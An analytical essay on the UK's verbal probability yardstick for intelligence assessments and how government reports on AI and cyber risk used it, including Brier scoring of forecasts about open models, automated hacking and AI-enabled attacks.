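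The serious worry about using numbers is false precision, which also troubled Kent's "poets" and Defence Intelligence. A reader who sees "42%" may well assume it was calculated. The analyst can reduce that risk by writing "about 40%", or "about 40%, and probably between 30% and 50%". The second version also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a yardstick term cannot do because its range is fixed however much the analyst knows. Mandel and Irwin concede that readers can misunderstand numbers too, for instance by taking "40%" to mean "at least 40%".

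From 2004 to 2011, Barnes had his unit put numbers beside the probability words, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues relate his account that staff resisted at first but got used to the practice, and that it drew more attention to the judgements themselves. This is one manager's report on one unit, so it is better evidence that the practice is workable than that it improves decisions.

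In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, the less numerate participants' interpretations of the words agreed less with the NATO scale. A verbal scale therefore doesn't solve the problem of readers who are bad with numbers, though helping them is another reason given for using words.

Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers*, accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that less numerate readers may misunderstand them. They argue that training and practice can ease these problems but not the faults of verbal probabilities, which are built in. But training might also teach people the yardstick. Most participants in these experiments had only minutes to learn a scale, while an official may read assessments every day for years. Some evidence suggests that even long practice isn't enough. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters learn to attach particular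 numbers to particular phrases, yet vary as much as other people when the context changes.

### The readers nobody tested

None of these experiments tested the current UK scale, with its seven numerical bands, on ministers or the officials who advise them. Dhami and colleagues used all seven terms but left out the numbers, partly so that they could compare the answers with three national and NATO scales. They had no access to decision-makers, and they say it is unknown how much a table would have improved the results.

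Older studies of how readers interpret intelligence terms have mixed results. Dhami and colleagues mention an early study in which readers of assessments attached lower numbers to the terms than the analysts who wrote them did. Dhami describes a 2015 experiment by Mandel in which students' average readings matched the intended meanings of a Canadian unit's terms well. This suggests that a carefully chosen verbal scale can work on average, but students are a poor guide to how a minister with a stake in the answer would read it.

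Researchers could usefully test this by giving officials the same assessment in yardstick terms with a table, in terms with ranges in brackets, and in plain numbers, then asking what they thought the chances were and what they would do in response. If experienced officials read "realistic possibility" as 45% and "remote chance" as a few per cent, much of the case against the UK terms would no longer hold, although combining judgements and describing very small chances would still be problems.

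## How has the UK government used the scale to assess AI risks?

The UK government has used the yardstick mainly to assess how AI helps criminals and hostile states, especially in cyber attacks. The papers it published in 2023 give experts' opinions and scenarios on the most disputed risk, that people lose control of advanced AI, but do not rate its likelihood on the yardstick.

### Three papers before the Bletchley summit

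On 25 October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper and two annexes. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented them as a three-part report based partly on intelligence assessments. Of the three, only *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* includes the yardstick, as a figure.

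The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, covers the most capable general-purpose models. It repeats one judgement from Annex B, that AI will "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, but omits the table defining the term. It also reports that many experts thought loss of control very improbable, while many were concerned that it was "a real possibility". A reader who knows that "realistic possibility" means 40–50% on the yardstick could easily mistake "a real possibility" for a forecast.

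The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) with help from over 50 experts. It concluded that nobody could rule out an existential threat from future AI, though many experts considered one "highly unlikely". On the yardstick, that would mean a 10–20% chance, which is alarming for an existential threat. The office probably meant much less, since it later wrote that many experts gave the risk a "very low likelihood". City AM's newspaper report *No10* attributed the phrase to the office's own experts.

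The Government Office for Science had reason not to give a single probability, since its experts' estimates for the arrival of human-level AI ranged from 2025 to never, and one yardstick term would have hidden that disagreement. It called quantitative forecasting a limited tool and instead wrote five scenarios for 2030, adding that "scenarios are not predictions". It has since updated them in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Scenarios let officials test a policy against several futures, but they don't help a minister decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

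Two later reports also appear not to use the yardstick. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Much of it covers how often models complete test tasks, and these success rates describe past attempts rather than forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research and expert disagreements. PHIA's rules do not apply to it because it is not a UK intelligence assessment.

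### Annex B in numbers

Annex B has more than a dozen judgements with yardstick terms. The table restates five of them as the chance that the event happens.

| Event | Term | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development slows | Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
| Open models become more capable than leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% |
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
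| Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, such as quantum computing | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45% |
| Developers release larger, better language models | Almost certain | 95–100% | 97.5% |

Some of these numbers are higher than the words suggest, and a minister may well have dismissed a risk described as "unlikely". The assessors used that word for full automation of hacking, which they gave nearly a one in three chance, although they also described experiments in finding vulnerabilities and evading detection as "significantly less mature" than other uses of AI in hacking.

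Other statements in the same annex have no probability range, such as that generative AI "has the potential" to enhance terrorists' capabilities and that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. These phrases are as vague as "might". The assessors also judged AI "more likely to" amplify existing risks than to create new ones, but this doesn't show how likely either outcome is, since the chances could be 90% and 60%, or 3% and 2%.

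The absence of terms from the scale matters most for the gravest subject in the annex, help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The assessors wrote that barriers to such attacks had been falling and that generative AI "could accelerate this trend", without using the scale to say how likely this was. They did use it for a more reassuring judgement, that the need for physical supplies would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks.

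They also gave no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the 30% for automated hacking was based on strong evidence or very little.

### When was "by 2025"?

"By 2025" could mean before the start of 2025 or before its end. The best clue is that Annex B gives two timeframes for the same judgement, that AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones. The timeframe is "by 2025" in the summary and "over the next 18 months" in the main text. Eighteen months from publication is 25 April 2025, but if the assessors wrote the sentence in mid-2023, they may have meant the start of 2025.

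April 2025 therefore seems the fairest deadline, with the end of 2025 as a check. Events of 2026 are too late on any reading.

AI progress does not seem to have slowed. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. The assessors did not say how they would measure the pace of development, so their judgement was correct only if METR's measure is fair.

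**Open models**, which anyone can download and adapt, came close to the leading commercial models but did not overtake them. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best closed model's lead on a public leaderboard fell from about 8% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During the rest of 2025, some open models scored highest on individual tests, but the strongest models overall were still closed.

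**Automated hacking.** In May 2025, just after the 18 months ended, the NCSC wrote that skilled attackers would still need to "remain in the loop". The end of 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that in November 2025 it disrupted an espionage campaign in which the attackers used an AI agent to orchestrate the attack. By the company's account at the time, the AI did most of the work but people still made a few important decisions, which is just short of full automation.

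The judgement about related technologies is too vague to score. Nobody can observe how fast quantum computing would have developed without generative AI, and "some of the technologies" might mean only one. On a loose reading, the event had already happened, since the UK government noted in the main paper that AI tools could already generate new proteins.

**Larger models.** Better models appeared, but developers had mostly stopped publishing the size of their best ones. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model when it released it in February 2025. This release was early enough for an April deadline but too late for one at the start of the year.

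Several other judgements are about as hard to check. Testing whether threats emerged "that have not been anticipated" would require a list of the threats the assessors had anticipated. The assessors also thought it highly likely that criminals' use of AI would make scams and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated. The NCSC (2024) supported this in its annual review, reporting that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. But this is one part of government confirming another's judgement, and it does not show how many attacks there would have been without AI.

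### How to score such judgements

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The open-model forecast of "highly unlikely" covers 10% to 20%, with a midpoint of 0.15. At that midpoint, the forecast scores (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225, because open models did not overtake. If they had, it would have scored (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225. The assessors' exact figure is not public, so the actual score could be anywhere from 0.01 (for 10%) to 0.04 (for 20%).

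Analysts get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an analyst believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which simplifies to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p. An analyst who believes 15% and reports it can expect a score of 0.1275. If the analyst instead writes "remote chance" to sound more decisive, and this is scored at the band's midpoint of 2.5%, the expected score is worse, at about 0.143.

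A single outcome cannot refute a probability and does little to confirm it. Suppose a second analyst had given open models a 30% chance of overtaking, compared with the first analyst's 15%. Open models did not overtake, an outcome to which the first analyst had given an 85% chance and the second 70%, so the result favours the first by only about 1.2 to 1.

Three of the five judgements in the table can be scored if the reader accepts the measures used above. Slowdown and automated hacking score 0.09 each and open models 0.0225, for an average of 0.0675. This is well below 0.25 but is weak evidence of skill. If the midpoints were exactly right and the events independent, the chance that none of the three would happen was 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 42%. Even without understanding AI, someone who had called all three a "remote chance" would have scored much better.

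A useful test needs hundreds of forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian unit where Barnes had analysts put numbers beside their probability terms. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their probabilities were close to how often the events occurred. Their main fault was underconfidence, or giving probabilities too close to 50%, which was worse on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy.

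The study shows that an intelligence organisation can score its forecasts, but it gives little indication of how accurate British forecasts about AI are. The Canadian forecasts came from a unit that covered the Middle East and Africa, where a forecaster can often do well by expecting things to stay as they are, which is a much riskier assumption about AI.

### The cyber centre's assessments

The National Cyber Security Centre has been the most regular user of the yardstick for AI. In January 2024, three months after the summit papers, it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The report's main judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years.

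The 2024 assessment did not fully follow the centre's rule of using the yardstick for every judgement. One table shows how much AI will help three kinds of attacker with five stages of an attack. Only one of its fifteen entries uses a yardstick term, a "realistic possibility" that AI improves the hacking tools of the most capable states. The others, such as "moderate uplift", give the size of the effect but not its probability.

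For all its judgements, the centre also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", meaning AI that would transform society. It did not say how probable a breakthrough was. Its "almost certainly" therefore applies only if there is no breakthrough, which is arguably the less worrying case.

The National Cyber Security Centre saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states already had enough malware to train an AI model to produce programs that evade detection. The yardstick is well suited to questions like this about hidden facts in the present, but outsiders can't check the answer.

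The NCSC published its second assessment in May 2025, with judgements covering the period to 2027. Some evidence on those judgements was available by late 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's account of attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for security testing that uses AI agents to carry out an attack.

| Judgement of May 2025 | Range | What the centre reported in November 2026 |
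|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing techniques, not creating new ones | 80–90% | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of them exploiting new weaknesses |
| More kinds of attacker gain AI-enabled tools | 80–90% | Attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are developed | 25–35% | Agents search exhaustively and learn from failures, but their tools offer typical attackers nothing new |

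The first two judgements look right so far, though the evidence for a rise in attacks is recent. Earlier in November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping to uncover far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

The third judgement is unsettled and may depend on what counts as "advanced". An agent that breaks into a poorly protected system by itself may be fully automated without being advanced. The deadline is again unclear, since "to 2027" could end in a few weeks or in a year. The situation is also changing quickly. In early December 2026 the centre published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

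The 2023 assessment rated full automation "unlikely", or about a 30% chance, over 18 months, and the 2025 assessment gave it the same rating over at least 20 months. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance is about 2.0% a month in the first case and between 1.1% and 1.8% in the second, depending on the deadline. Taken literally, these figures mean the government thought full automation was no more imminent in 2025 than in 2023, despite the progress in between. The two judgements may describe different things, "computer hacking" in general and "advanced" attacks, but a reader who sees "unlikely" in both cannot tell whether the assessors changed their minds.

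A similar problem appears in the centre's 2026 annual review. In May 2025 the centre said AI would "almost certainly" make elements of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. The summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. On the yardstick, the probability fell from at least 95% to 80–90% while the evidence was growing. The most likely explanation is that the NCSC did not compare the summary with the earlier wording.

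Politicians and journalists change the words further. Presenting the May 2025 assessment, the minister Pat McFadden turned "almost certainly" into a certainty by saying that AI "is going to" increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. The centre had also written that AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, but Tech Monitor's report on the speech changed this to "likely", which can mean as little as 55% on the yardstick. In November 2026 the centre judged a threat from AI-powered malware "highly likely", but the headline of Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, described such malware as "likely" to hit UK infrastructure by 2028.

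### Does anyone keep score?

No UK body appears to have published accuracy scores for its intelligence assessments, on AI or anything else. The NCSC has now issued a third AI assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The second assessment built on the first but did not say which of the earlier judgements had come true.

In 2020 the government started Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting tournament that scores the probabilities officials give to future events. It tests the participants rather than the assessments that reach ministers. Departments may also keep private records of how their judgements turned out.

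Before publishing the AI assessments, analysts would need to record their exact estimates, fix a date and define the event. The centre's judgement on automated attacks could have read: "It is unlikely (about 30%) that by 31 December 2027 an AI system will break into a well-defended UK network and steal data from it without human direction after the target is chosen." Someone outside the team would then have to decide whether the event had happened, which might be difficult because victims often don't know how much of an attack was automated.
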